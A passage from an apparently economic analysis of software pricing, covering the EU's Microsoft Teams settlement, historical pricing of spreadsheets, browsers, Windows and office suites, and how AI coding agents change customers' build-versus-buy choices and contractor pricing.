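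The case ended in September 2025 with a settlement, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. Microsoft agreed to sell its packages without Teams at a reduced price, to let competing products connect to its own, and to let European customers take their messages out of Teams. After consulting competitors and customers, the Commission got Microsoft to widen the price gap between some packages with and without Teams by 50%. The promises on connections and data last ten years, and the rest last seven. They are legally binding, and breaking them could cost Microsoft up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission made no finding that Microsoft had broken the law.

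Microsoft published minimum price gaps between its packages with and without Teams, ranging from €1 per user a month on the package for frontline workers to €8 on its main packages for large companies. It applied them worldwide from November 2025. Suppose a company values Teams at €10 per user a month and a competing service at €14. If Teams comes free with the package, the competitor can charge at most €4. If the package without Teams costs €8 less, the competitor can charge up to €12. A service that costs €5 per user a month to run would lose money in the first case and could do well in the second.

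The settlement fixes the price difference between packages with and without Teams, but Microsoft still sets the prices themselves. Microsoft could comply by charging more for packages with Teams, so the settlement gives competitors room to sell but doesn't guarantee that customers' total bills will fall. The right to export messages addresses one switching cost, and agents may make that right more valuable, since a competitor could use them to rebuild a company's old conversations in its own service. But a company that wants to leave still has to persuade its staff, and often its clients, to use something else.

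Coding agents have opposite effects on bundling. They make it cheaper for a large seller to copy a successful single-purpose program and add it to a package, but also cheaper for a newcomer to build a whole package of its own. The first effect probably matters more at present, because the large seller can offer its copy to millions of existing customers at once.

The cost of running AI features makes bundling them less profitable. By the 41% rule, if the customer who values an AI assistant most would pay $100 a month for it, including it in a large bundle is unprofitable once it costs more than about $41 a month to run. Customers who value it little would still run up computing costs if they used it heavily. Sellers can cover light use with the price of an existing subscription, as the vendors Hwang describes may be doing. They have good reason to limit heavier use or charge for it separately.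 If they charge separately, a newcomer that sells only an AI product would compete with a rival whose price customers can see.

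## How software was priced before AI coding tools

Software has been cheap to copy since at least around 1980, when companies began selling boxed programs for personal computers, so software markets since then provide a test of the models in the last three sections.

### Spreadsheets and word processors up to 1990

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, had a list price of $250. *Major Markets*, by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, describes the competition that followed. A 1982 magazine article compared 18 spreadsheets. In January 1983 Lotus launched a better one, 1-2-3, at $495, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. Two years later IBM had a spreadsheet for $80 and several small companies sold near-copies of 1-2-3 at lower prices, but none had much success, and Lotus kept charging about $500.

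Word processors cost about the same and had even more sellers. BYTE (1984), a computer magazine, listed WordPerfect at $495. PC Magazine reviewed 57 word processors around the time WordPerfect took the lead in 1986, according to a timeline from the IEEE Computer Society.

Two studies of spreadsheets help explain why cheap rivals had so little effect. Both used hedonic regression, which compares products with different combinations of features to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. Gandal's *Hedonic price indexes for spreadsheets* analysed 91 listings from 1986 to 1991. Its estimates imply that a spreadsheet able to exchange files with Lotus 1-2-3 cost about 93% more than an otherwise similar one that couldn't. The Lotus brand added a further 58%.

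*Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* (Brynjolfsson and Kemerer, 1996) found that spreadsheet programs with Lotus's menu layout cost 46% more on average. A program with 1% more existing users cost 0.75% more, so one with twice as many users as a rival would cost about 68% more. These premiums may partly reflect unmeasured quality, since better programs also attract more users.

A company could earn part of the compatibility premium by copying Lotus's menus and commands. Lotus sued several companies that did, and won against Paperback Software and Mosaic Software. Borland, a larger rival, removed the feature that ran users' 1-2-3 macros (saved sequences of commands) before winning its case on appeal in 1995.

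Customers still got more for their money each year. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer found that prices rose slightly between 1987 and 1992, but quality-adjusted prices fell 16% a year, or 58% over the five years. Gandal estimated an annual fall of 15% after inflation, and Mayo and Young (1993), in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software*, estimated 10.4%.

### The price war of the 1990s

Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990, and users began moving to it from DOS, the older text-based system. They needed new versions of their programs to take advantage of Windows, so even loyal Lotus and WordPerfect customers had a reason to compare products again.

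Software sellers cut prices in the early 1990s to win customers. *Software Companies Brace for Price War* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that programs that shops had sold for $300 to $400 were dropping to $100 or less in some cases. People who had paid $1,000 or $1,500 for a computer were typically unwilling to spend another $400 on one program. Microsoft launched its Access database at $99 for three months, against a list price of $495. *Tech Plunge Begs Question* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that in August 1993 Borland cut the price of the new version of its Quattro Pro spreadsheet to $49.95, while the rival spreadsheets 1-2-3 and Excel cost $300 to $400. Borland's chief executive, Philippe Kahn, told Tech Monitor that his company was in the upgrade business, so he was giving up money on the first sale to earn it on later ones.

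Lotus and Microsoft both kept the list prices of their spreadsheets close to $500, but Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the average amount a seller received per copy had dropped to about $50 by 1997, over 80% less than in 1988. Many copies were sold as cheaper upgrades, pre-installed on new computers, or as part of a suite.

Microsoft led the move to suites, which combined a word processor, a spreadsheet and other programs. Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2018), in *Ain't it “suite”?*, report that sales of suites for Windows rose from 0.6 million in 1992 to 38.8 million in 1998, while sales of separate spreadsheets fell from 3.4 million to 2.0 million. Microsoft, Lotus and the successive owners of WordPerfect took 94% of the revenue from office software between 1991 and 1998. Microsoft cut its prices when Lotus and WordPerfect won modest shares of the suite market in 1996, and by the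 end of 1998 it dominated the market.

Gandal and colleagues estimate that introducing the suite raised profits by 75–80%. Customers also gained, but less than sellers did. People who valued one program highly tended to value the other, and the suite drew in buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. The researchers had only 62 data points, and many of their estimates are not statistically significant.

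### Whether Microsoft pushed prices down

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that Microsoft lowered software prices even where it dominated. According to The Register's *MS pushes prices down, not up, claims study* (1999), they found that average prices fell 65% between 1988 and 1995 in ten categories where Microsoft competed, but only 15% in five where it had no product. They call the test somewhat crude, and Microsoft may have chosen markets that were about to grow quickly and become cheaper anyway. The Register objected that bundling accounted for most of the fall. The average price of Word was $46 by 1997, but it was hard to buy Word by itself for that.

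Liebowitz and Margolis also compare Apple's Macintosh with the PC. Microsoft's share of the Macintosh market in 1988–90 was 40 to 60 percentage points higher than its share of the PC market. Yet until 1993 Word cost over 80% more on the PC, where WordPerfect was the leader. They infer that Microsoft feared new rivals even where it was dominant. WordPerfect's high price may also have made it easier for Microsoft to charge a high one on the PC. In either case, the price depended on more than the number of sellers.

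*Price Indexes for Microsoft's Personal Computer Software Products* (Abel, Berndt and White, 2003) used better data, from Microsoft's own sales records. Microsoft originally sponsored the research for use in its antitrust disputes. The economists compared each version's price with its price a year earlier, separately for each type of sale, so that a shift towards cheaper kinds of licence would not look like a price cut.

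| Product | Price change, mid-1993 to mid-2001 |
|---|---|
| Word, sold separately | −50% |
| Excel, sold separately | −9% |
| Office suite | −32% |
| Word, including copies in suites | −59% |
| Excel, including copies in suites | −49% |
| Desktop operating systems | −3% |
| All of these products | −29% |

The method misses improvements in quality and any price rise that comes with a new version. The overall index fell by only 0.6% a year from 1997 to 2001, so nearly all of the 29% drop came earlier, while Lotus and WordPerfect were still serious competitors. Afterwards, Microsoft largely stopped cutting prices but, at least by this measure, did not raise them to recover what it had given up.

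### A paid browser against a free one

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994. Businesses paid roughly $40 to $50 a copy, though students and people trying it out could use it free. Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995 and never charged for it. Reviewers thought its first version was clearly worse than Navigator, but by late 1997 they were about evenly split between the two browsers. In January 1998 Netscape made Navigator free as well.

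Microsoft's reasons for giving away its browser came out in the US government's 1998 antitrust case against the company. Netscape's browser, Navigator, ran on many operating systems, so if developers wrote programs to run inside it, customers would have less need for Windows. Steven McGeady, an Intel executive, testified that Microsoft's Paul Maritz had planned to give Microsoft's browser away to "cut off Netscape's air supply", according to the Department of Justice. In 1997 some Microsoft employees proposed charging for parts of its browser, but senior executives refused because they wanted half the market first.

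The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Microsoft spent about $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and $30 million marketing it. Computer makers and others took about 89 million copies of Windows in 1998, according to Gandal and colleagues, so the browser cost Microsoft about $1.45 per copy, not counting payments to partners, such as a bounty to the internet provider AOL for each subscriber who switched browsers. Windows customers' money therefore funded the free browser, and Microsoft expected to recover the cost by protecting its Windows business.

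Microsoft might have made its browser free anyway. Judge Jackson noted that IBM had already announced free browsing software for its own operating system, OS/2. He also found that the public had benefited because competition pushed Netscape to improve Navigator. Browsers have stayed free, but the money now comes from search advertising. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

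### Why Windows cost so little

In the late 1990s, about 90% of personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems. Computer makers paid about $60 for each copy of Windows, far below what the simple monopoly model predicts.

Windows was a small part of the price of a computer. Suppose that the rest of the computer costs $1,000, that another copy of Windows costs Microsoft nothing, and that a 1% rise in the price of the whole machine loses e% of its buyers. The most profitable price is then:

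price of Windows = 1,000 ÷ (e − 1)

If a 1% rise in computer prices drives away 2% of buyers (e = 2), the best price for Windows is $1,000. If e is 3, the best price is $500. A price of $60 would be best only if e were nearly 18, meaning that a 1% rise drove away almost a fifth of buyers. Microsoft's expert witness, the MIT economist Richard Schmalensee, put the monopoly price at between $900 and $2,000 and argued that Microsoft must therefore face real competition.

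Microsoft also sold Office to many Windows users, which gave it a reason to keep computers cheap. But if each extra computer brought in $100 of profit from Office, the best price for Windows with e at 2 would fall only from $1,000 to $800, so Office can explain some of the gap but not most of it.

Microsoft's side argued that the competition came from products that didn't yet exist. It said a company that charged $1,000 would give rivals a strong incentive to replace it, and that software leaders had fallen before, as Lotus did. Microsoft (1998) also compared its prices with those of rivals, saying that upgrading to Windows 98 cost $89, against $110 for OS/2 and $99 for Apple's system. Webster (1999), in *Summary of Written Testimony of Microsoft Witness Professor Richard L. Schmalensee*, quotes Schmalensee's claim that quality-adjusted prices had "declined tremendously". *Hedonic Price Indexes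 for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites* later supported that claim, with an estimated fall of 15–18% a year for operating systems from 1984 to 2000. But a monopolist can also improve its product, so falling quality-adjusted prices don't show that Microsoft had competition.

The government argued that Microsoft could choose its price without worrying about rivals. The Register's *DoJ expert* (1998) reported testimony that Microsoft had considered $49, $89 and $129 for the Windows 98 upgrade. Judge Jackson found that a Microsoft study had identified $89 as the price that would bring in the most revenue. When Windows 98 came out, Microsoft also raised the price that computer makers paid for Windows 95. The Department of Justice quoted its economist Franklin Fisher as saying that in a competitive market the price of the older product would have stayed the same or fallen.

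Someone considering the $89 upgrade could keep using Windows 95 for free, which limited what Microsoft could charge for the upgrade. Buyers of a new computer with the $60 copy did not have that choice, because the licence did not let people move Windows from an old machine.

Judge Jackson concluded in November 1999 that the evidence couldn't show whether Microsoft charged less than the most profitable price. He thought a low price was consistent with monopoly power anyway, since it brought in more Windows users, which attracted more programs and made it harder for a rival to enter the market. Microsoft also used some of its power to impose conditions on computer makers instead of charging them more. Gateway and IBM, which resisted its demands, paid more for Windows than Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard did.

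In both explanations, Microsoft gives up profit now to keep its position later. They differ on whether that counts as competition or as a way of preventing it. If fear of new rivals did hold the price down, Windows is a real example of the threat of entry described earlier.

### Free software on servers and desktops

Linux, an open-source operating system that Linus Torvalds first released in 1991, runs most web servers and all 500 of the fastest supercomputers, but only a few per cent of desktop computers.

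Linux suited servers because many companies already used Unix, a family of operating systems whose commands and conventions Linux follows, so they could move their programs with little rewriting. A server also tends to run only a few programs, and the people who use those programs never see the operating system. A company with 1,000 servers avoided buying 1,000 licences. Many of these companies still pay for tested updates and support for Linux. Red Hat sells these through subscriptions that long started at about $350 a year per server, and IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019.

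On the desktop, people needed the thousands of programs that worked only on Windows. Judge Jackson found that Windows 98 had almost 10,000 interfaces, the functions that programs call to use the operating system. IBM invested massively in the mid-1990s to reproduce enough of Windows' interfaces for OS/2 to run Windows programs, but failed. Coding agents could make such copying much cheaper, though the original's undocumented behaviour would still cause trouble.

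Competition from Linux, which is free, lowered the price of Windows on netbooks, the small, cheap laptops that Asus began selling in 2007. The first netbooks ran Linux, and people used them mainly for the web, so they had less need for Windows programs. Microsoft responded by continuing to sell its older system, Windows XP, for netbooks. Press reports in 2009 said it received under $15 per netbook, compared with $50 to $60 for its newer system on an ordinary computer. Windows was soon on most netbooks.

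Free office suites have had less effect. OpenOffice, released as open source in 2000, and its successor LibreOffice read and write Microsoft's files, but complicated documents can lose their layout. Microsoft sold Office Home and Student 2007 for $149, and its successor, Office Home 2024, for $149.99. The older package covered three computers and the newer one covers one, so a family with three computers now pays three times as much before inflation. After inflation, a buyer with one computer pays about a third less.

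Munich shows how hard it was for a large organisation to leave Microsoft. The city decided in 2004 to move to Linux and free office software, and had converted about 15,000 computers by 2013. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. Supporters of the project blamed politics for the reversal, while critics complained about exchanging files with other public bodies. Microsoft has responded to free competitors mainly with another example of versioning, a free, simpler Office for web browsers that it introduced in 2010.

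### Mobile apps after 2008

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008. Within days it had more than 800 apps, about a quarter of them free and over 90% priced below $10. A single developer could write an app in weeks and reach every iPhone owner, and Apple took 30% of any sale. By 2013, 90% of the iPhone apps tracked by the analytics firm Flurry were free, and the average price was 19 cents.

Most apps were easy to replace, and sellers also found other ways to earn money. From October 2009 Apple let free apps sell extras, and from 2016 it let every kind of app charge by subscription. A seller that gave its app away could reach millions of people, show them advertisements, and charge the keenest users much more than 99 cents. King, the maker of the free game Candy Crush Saga, took in about $1.9 billion in 2013, though only about 4% of its monthly players paid anything.

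Sensor Tower found that the top 1% of app publishers, about 1,500 companies, took 93% of app revenue in the third quarter of 2019. The other 151,000 shared $1.5 billion, an average of about $10,000 each for the quarter. Spending has held up since the early years, when a paid app usually cost 99 cents. The figures given earlier for the third quarter of 2026 come to about $1.20 per download, including spending on older apps.

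### Gross margins

Narayanan and Kapur write in *Up the Stack* that companies selling software to businesses have kept 75% or more of their revenue as gross margin for decades. They give three reasons: copies cost nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and a program stays useful long enough to spread its development cost over many years.

Free copying alone would not have been enough to keep software prices high. Narayanan and Kapur describe how telecom companies in the late 1990s increased network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Carrying more data over an existing cable costs very little, but one company's capacity was as good as another's, and prices crashed.

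In its financial year to January 2025, Salesforce had a gross margin of 77% but an operating margin of only 19%. It spent 35% of its revenue on sales and marketing and 14% on research and development. Much of its gross profit therefore went toward competing for customers, as in Sutton's account.

### Comparing the cases

| Market | Serious rivals | Price | Factor that best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
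| Spreadsheets, 1983–90 | One leader, many cheap copies | About $500 list price | Compatibility with Lotus |
| Spreadsheets, 1990–97 | Three | About $50 received per copy by 1997 | The move to Windows, then suites |
| Browsers, 1995–98 | Two | From about $40–50 to zero | Microsoft earned its money from Windows |
| Windows, 1990s | None | About $60 on a new computer | Disputed: future rivals, or building up users |
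| Server operating systems | Several | Free, with paid support | Easy move from Unix |
| Office suites since 2000 | Free suites and web programs | About $150, hardly changed | File compatibility and habit |
| Mobile apps since 2008 | Thousands | Near zero, with charges inside the app | Easy replacement and other income |

The number of sellers was a poor guide to software prices. A word processor could list for $495 even with dozens on the market, while competition among three companies cut spreadsheet prices by 80%. But apps became almost free once there were many of them, probably because users had little to lose by switching and sellers could earn money in other ways.

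Free rivals also affected prices differently. Internet Explorer forced Netscape to stop charging for Navigator within three years, and competition from Linux lowered the price of Windows on netbooks, but free office suites have coexisted with a paid one for more than two decades. Browser users gave up little by switching because Navigator and Internet Explorer opened the same web pages, but an office worker who switches suites still has to exchange files with everyone who hasn't.

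None of the business markets combined low entry costs with low switching costs. Office software in the early 1990s came closest because many customers were changing programs anyway, but writing a competitive suite was still so expensive that only three companies produced one.

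## Building software instead of buying it

In each of those markets, customers chose among products that other companies had written. Some could have hired programmers to write their own, but a custom program usually cost far more than a licence. Coding agents narrow that difference, and a customer that can build its own tool can resist a high price even if no new seller enters the market.

### How a threat to build limits the price

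Suppose a vendor charges a company $25 per user a month for a program that costs the vendor $5 to run, and the company could build an equally good tool for the equivalent of $20. The vendor would lose the customer at $25, so it cuts its price to just under $20 and keeps a margin of nearly $15. The company builds nothing, but the option to build has made the program about a fifth cheaper. A count of home-made tools would not capture this saving.

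A vendor can usually undercut a customer's plan to build its own software, because the vendor has already paid for its program and the customer would have to pay for a second one. But a vendor that charges everyone the same price may let a few customers go to protect its margin on the rest (Klemperer's "fat-cat" effect). With 100 customers of equal size, cutting the price from $25 to $20 raises profit only if more than 25 of them would otherwise leave to build their own. Private discounts avoid this problem, but they help only the customers that can threaten to build.

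The threat also has to be believable. The vendor must think the company has people who could write the tool and would still be there to fix it two years later.

### Adding up the two costs

The $20 in that example stands for a long list of costs. Ripon Malo, Zimeng Yu and Tong Qiu of the University of Utah set out the list in *The Customer Is the Builder*. They compare the two options for one customer, one task and a fixed period:

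cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

cost of building = writing + checking + moving the data + hosting + upkeep + (chance of failure × cost of a failure)

They compare tasks rather than whole products, because a company that only crops pictures and removes backgrounds doesn't need all of Photoshop. They then adjust for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust, which can favour either building or buying. They don't estimate any of these costs, so the figures below are invented.

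A company with 200 employees rents a program that sends purchase requests to the right manager. The program costs $25 per user a month, or $60,000 a year, and the company compares its options over three years. Maintaining a home-made tool with agents would cost $25,000 a year. A serious failure would cost $150,000. The chance of one is 10% if the company's own developers write the code and 20% if agents do, because fewer people would then understand the tool.

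| Cost over three years | Buying | Building without agents | Building with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $180,000 | | |
| Integration, administration and lock-in | $20,000 | | |
| Writing the tool | | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Checking it | | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Moving the data | | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Hosting | | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Upkeep | | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Risk of failure | | $15,000 | $30,000 |
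| Total | $200,000 | $430,000 | $190,000 |
| Highest price the vendor can charge, per user a month | | $56.90 | $23.60 |

The last row shows the subscription price at which buying and building cost the same. Buying costs the company $20,000 on top of the subscription, so once it can build for $190,000, it will pay at most $170,000 in subscriptions over the three years. Without agents, the limit is far above the $25 price, so it has no effect. With agents, the vendor has to cut its price by about 6%.

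Writing the tool makes up only $30,000 of the $190,000. If agents wrote it for free, the limit would fall to $19.40. If the chance of failure were 40% instead of 20%, the limit would rise to $27.80, and the vendor could keep its current price. The vendor could also keep that price if having a supplier to call when something breaks were worth $30,000 to the company.

Most of the measured progress has been in writing code. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the tasks in one coding test cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. In a test where models build web applications from short descriptions, recent models scored between 86% and 92% on checks of whether the features worked. This test supplies a prepared environment and doesn't measure security or later repairs.

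A company that builds its own tool also has to deploy, operate and troubleshoot it, and developers use AI less for that work than for writing code. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% use it to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

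Building also makes more financial sense for large customers, because much of the cost is the same however many people use the tool. With the same building costs, a company with 50 employees would need to be paying more than $94 per user for building to make sense. For a company with 1,000 employees, that threshold would be under $5, though a tool for that many people would cost more to host and do more damage when it failed. A dental practice that pays $1,200 a year for its appointment book can't justify even a few days of a developer's time, so it still has to rely mainly on competition between sellers to keep the price down.

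### Which programs are worth building

Klotz sorts business applications by how complex they are, how specific they are to one company and how heavily the law regulates them. He bases the sorting on economic theory and on what agents could do in early 2026.

| Kind of application | Examples | What Klotz recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Simple general tools | Internal reports, basic approval processes | Build, unless connections to other products matter a great deal |
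| Custom applications that set a company apart | Features for customers, the company's own analysis tools | Consider building first |
| Regulated standard applications | Health records, financial reporting | Buy from a certified vendor |
| Critical core systems | Core banking, company-wide accounting and supply systems | Buy, but consider building add-ons |

A company must also have the skills to direct agents and check their work. Klotz argues that companies below a certain skill level can't build their own software, however cheap the code is. Regulated programs stay with vendors partly because of liability. Suppliers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code, so a hospital that wrote its own records system would be liable for every fault in it. The hospital would also have to produce the compliance documents that an established vendor already has.

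The option to build software should lower prices most for programs that have few good rivals but are simple enough for a customer to copy the part it uses. Add-ons to large systems are a good example. A bank that would never write its own core system might write a reporting module for it, which would make it harder for the vendor to charge extra for its own version. Simple general tools often have many sellers already, so the option to build may lower their prices only a little more. Custom applications often have no vendor to undercut, so building them adds new software instead of making existing software cheaper.

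### Alternatives, installs and a suite written in twelve days

Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, including Adobe Photoshop, Grammarly, Notion and Trello, before looking for replacements, so that they wouldn't pick only the famous cases. They searched GitHub and other sites and found 1,211 candidates, of which 575 open-source projects passed an automatic screen. The 575 is an upper limit because the screen relied partly on keyword matches. When the researchers counted only projects that named the product they were replacing and had more support from other GitHub users, they found 45.

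A third of the 575 alternatives dated from after February 2025, when coding agents arrived. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a narrow tool for recording a screen, were that recent. QuillBot, which rewords sentences, gained none in that period. A general AI assistant can already do some of that job, so a customer may need neither QuillBot nor a replacement. In a smaller sample, alternatives from the agent period had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. Older projects have had longer to recruit contributors, but a buyer would still worry about who will repair a program with only four.

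The suite of imitations that Alderson pointed to suggests how quickly software can now be written. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its makers started 12 applications imitating products such as Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. The suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work, and at least 61% of the recorded changes credited an AI tool.

The makers call nine of the applications alpha versions and three pre-alpha. They rate them between 38% and 62% ready for real work, with a median of 50%, and the remaining half may take much longer than the first. People downloaded the project's files 4.1 million times, though that figure includes automatic updates. The suite is also a poor example of a customer building its own software, since more than 800 outsiders proposed changes to the code.

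Bruno, an open-source rival to Postman, has made more progress against a paid product than AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion. Developers use Bruno and Postman to test the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Homebrew, a free tool for installing programs on Apple computers, publishes how often people install each one. Bruno had 75,820 installs in the latest year, up from almost nothing. That was 54% of Postman's total, while AppFlowy had only 2.4% of Notion's. Postman's installs still more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, to 139,258. Installs aren't the same as paid accounts, though. Bruno is also older than ChatGPT, so its creation can't be credited to AI. Its users are developers, who can judge a replacement and change tools by themselves.

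### Why the national accounts could miss a shift

Malo and colleagues found in the US national accounts that in-house software fell from 14.0% of American firms' software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. If companies were replacing purchases with their own tools on a large scale, the in-house share should have risen.

The statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. Suppose a company employs ten developers at $150,000 each. They finish three tools one year, then start using agents and finish six the next. The accounts show $1.5 million of in-house software in both years. If the company then keeps only eight developers, the figure drops to $1.2 million, even if those eight finish more tools than the ten did before agents. The in-house share can therefore fall while firms build more software.

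This method doesn't count a tool that an accountant makes with an agent, because the accountant isn't a developer. The packaged share can also rise because vendors charge more. The data end in 2025, before the newest and most capable agents. A customer that gets a discount by threatening to build its own software isn't counted as a builder. The series is good evidence against a large shift of developers and money from vendors to in-house teams by 2025, but it can't rule out many small replacements.

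### Two surveys that measure different things

Surveys measure the choice between building and buying more directly. Two often-quoted figures from 2026 are that 32% of organisations have chosen to build instead of buy, and that 18.6% of developers who build in-house are replacing paid vendors.

The 32% comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that collected 1,719 responses between 4 May and 8 June. McKinsey asked whether the respondent's organisation had skipped one or more software purchases, whether of whole products or single features, on the grounds that AI coding tools let it make its own. Only people whose organisations regularly used AI answered. If none of the other organisations had made such a decision, the share for the whole sample would be about 28%.

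Because the threshold is "one or more", a company that considers 50 purchases a year and drops one counts the same as a company that drops 40. A forgone feature might have cost $500 or $500,000, and McKinsey didn't ask whether the replacement worked. The answers ranged from 17% in the public sector to 41% in technology, with healthcare second highest at 39%. The healthcare figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Klotz's advice to buy regulated software, since a hospital can write a staff rota tool while still buying its records system. Only 47 people answered for healthcare, so the true figure could easily be 14 points higher or lower.

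The 18.6% comes from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, whose *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Malo and colleagues report that 13,338 of those respondents build software in-house and described what it was for. The most common answers were small scripts (77.3%) and internal tools for their team (63.0%). The 18.6% who were replacing paid vendors come to about 2,500 people.

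McKinsey asked people at all levels, many of them executives, about anything their organisation had done, including avoiding a purchase. Stack Overflow asked developers who chose to take part about their own work. Suppose there are 100 companies with 50 developers each, and in 32 of them a single developer has written a tool that saved the company a purchase. McKinsey's question would give 32%, while asking all 5,000 developers about their own work would give less than 1%. The surveys' figures of 32% and 18.6% therefore can't be compared, and the gap between them doesn't show a decline between early summer and October.

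Other surveys had results similar to McKinsey's but come from interested parties. Retool, which sells software for building internal tools, reports in *The build vs. buy shift* that 35% of teams had replaced at least some functions of one subscription program and that 78% planned to build more tools in 2026. In July the consultancy EY (2026) reported that many senior American executives were having custom software built in-house, but that most were also reconsidering their approach because of the cost of using AI.

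None of these figures measures how much money vendors have lost. Malo and colleagues propose running comparable surveys by 2028 to see whether the 18.6% has risen. If the threat is real, they expect vendors of easily copied programs to be under visible pressure on prices, packaging or revenue by 2031. They accept that the strong form of their warning is wrong if agents keep improving and paid replacement stays flat.

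### What Klarna replaced

Klarna is the best-known company to have dropped large vendors. In August 2024 Siemiatkowski told investors that the bank had stopped using Salesforce and would soon stop using Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. Many people took this to mean that AI had replaced both.

Siemiatkowski corrected that account in March 2025. Klarna had moved information scattered across many programs into an internal system built around a database from another vendor, Neo4j, and had not handed its customer records to a language model. Its developers then used AI coding tools to write the screens employees use. He said the company had closed about 1,200 software services along the way. For personnel records, Klarna reportedly switched vendors instead of building its own software, moving to Deel, a competitor of Workday.

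He also doubted that most companies would copy Klarna, and thought it more likely that a few vendors would do the same consolidation and sell it to everyone else. Klarna had the unusual advantage of already employing many engineers. Some of its benefit came from putting its records in one place, which a company could also do with bought software. *Per-Seat SaaS Is Breaking* (Aleinikov, 2026) still cites Klarna as a real case supporting the claim that per-user subscriptions are failing. The case better supports a narrower claim, that a company with good engineers can do without some expensive vendors while relying on others.

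Smaller replacements are closer to the worked example. Retool's *Build vs buy report 2026* describes one at Harmonic, which runs a platform for finding start-up companies. Its head of automation, Miles Konstantin, rebuilt a $20,000-a-year tool because doing so took less time than waiting for the vendor's support to answer. Harmonic now runs 33 internal applications, which it built in Retool, so part of the spending moved to another vendor.

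Lucid, a software company, had a similar experience with Archie, a tool for researching customer accounts. Its product team looked at commercial products, then wrote its own using data it already held. Malo and colleagues report that the team described the cost of running the tool, reviewing its code and securing it, and was unsure who would maintain it. Both stories come from companies that sell software and chose to publish them, and companies whose home-made tools failed have less reason to do so.

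### When the customer pays for the hours

Companies can also pay contractors or IT-services firms to build software for them. These suppliers write each program to order, so they should pass on much of any saving on code through lower prices.

A project that needs 1,000 hours at $100 an hour costs $100,000. If each developer produces 30% more, matching the measured gain in releases, the project needs about 770 hours and costs $77,000. AI tools add about $4,100, based on the $856 per developer a month that He and colleagues reported and 160 working hours a month. The price falls to roughly $81,000, a cut of 19%. The same 30% gain let a subscription vendor save less than $5 on every $100 of revenue.

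The contract determines who gets the saving at first. If the customer pays by the hour, the bill shrinks as soon as the work goes faster, unless the contractor raises its rate. An hourly rate of about $130 would cancel the saving. If the price was fixed in advance, the contractor keeps the saving until the next contract, when rivals with the same tools can bid.

Large IT-services firms often run a client's systems under multi-year contracts, so the renewal is when the price can change. Suppose a client pays $10 million a year, of which $7 million covers labour, and AI reduces the labour by 20%. A rival could offer the same work for $8.6 million. If moving to the rival would cost $1 million, or $200,000 a year over a five-year contract, the current firm can keep the client by charging just under $8.8 million a year. The client gets most of the saving. New work may still raise the firm's total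 revenue, so stable revenue doesn't rule out lower prices at renewal.

Clients can also bring the work in-house. Lieven Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, says that until recently many executives thought moving quickly on AI meant finding an outside partner, but that they now ask what they need to build the tools themselves. An IT-services firm that keeps all the savings from AI therefore risks losing work to the client's own staff as well as to a rival.

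The national accounts give some indirect evidence. Custom software's share of software investment fell from 39.7% in 2022 to 37.1% in 2025, a bigger drop than in-house software's. In-house and packaged software made up the rest. Lower prices for custom software would produce that result, but so would fewer custom projects or faster growth in packaged software.

Hourly rates depend on the demand for developers as well as their speed. The job site Indeed keeps an index of American job advertisements for software developers, set at 100 in February 2020. It was about 234 two years later, 143 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and 78 by early October 2026. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT and coding agents, and advertisements have risen 16% since January 2025. If cheaper projects lead customers to order many more of them, rates could rise and offset part of the saving.

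### What the freelance marketplaces reported

Price changes should appear early on Upwork and Fiverr, two websites where customers hire freelancers, because jobs are small and customers can easily try someone else. Malo and colleagues compare the two companies' results for the second quarter of 2026 with those from a year earlier.

| | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Active customers | −4.1% | −21.9% |
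| Spending or revenue on the marketplace | −3.6% (value of all work) | −15.5% (Fiverr's marketplace revenue) |
| Other results | Operating earnings up 12.3%, AI-related work rising | Spending per customer up |

Fiverr's managers said AI caused part of the fall by reducing demand and site visits for the work easiest to automate. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) similarly found that demand for freelance jobs that are easy to automate weakened compared with demand for jobs that need manual skills.

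Neither company's figures measure prices, though. Both sites also sell design, writing, translation and other services, so a fall in orders for logos would look the same as a fall in orders for code. Customers may have left because an AI assistant now does the job, because fewer of them found the site, or because small businesses were spending less. Both companies' shares had also lost much of their value before coding agents arrived.

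Fiverr's spending per customer could have risen without freelancers charging more. Suppose a marketplace has ten customers who each spend $100 and ten who each spend $500, and five of the small customers start using AI instead of hiring freelancers. Total spending falls by 8% and the number of customers by 25%, but average spending rises from $300 to $367, though no freelancer has changed a price. A better test would track quotes for one standard software job, such as building a small online shop, from before AI coding agents to now.

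## The cost of running AI features and the power of model suppliers

AI can make the same program cheaper to write but more expensive to supply, because the seller pays for computing every time a customer uses an AI feature. Sellers pass part of that extra cost on to customers even when no rival enters or leaves the market. Most of the money they spend on this computing goes to a few model companies, which may have market power of their own.

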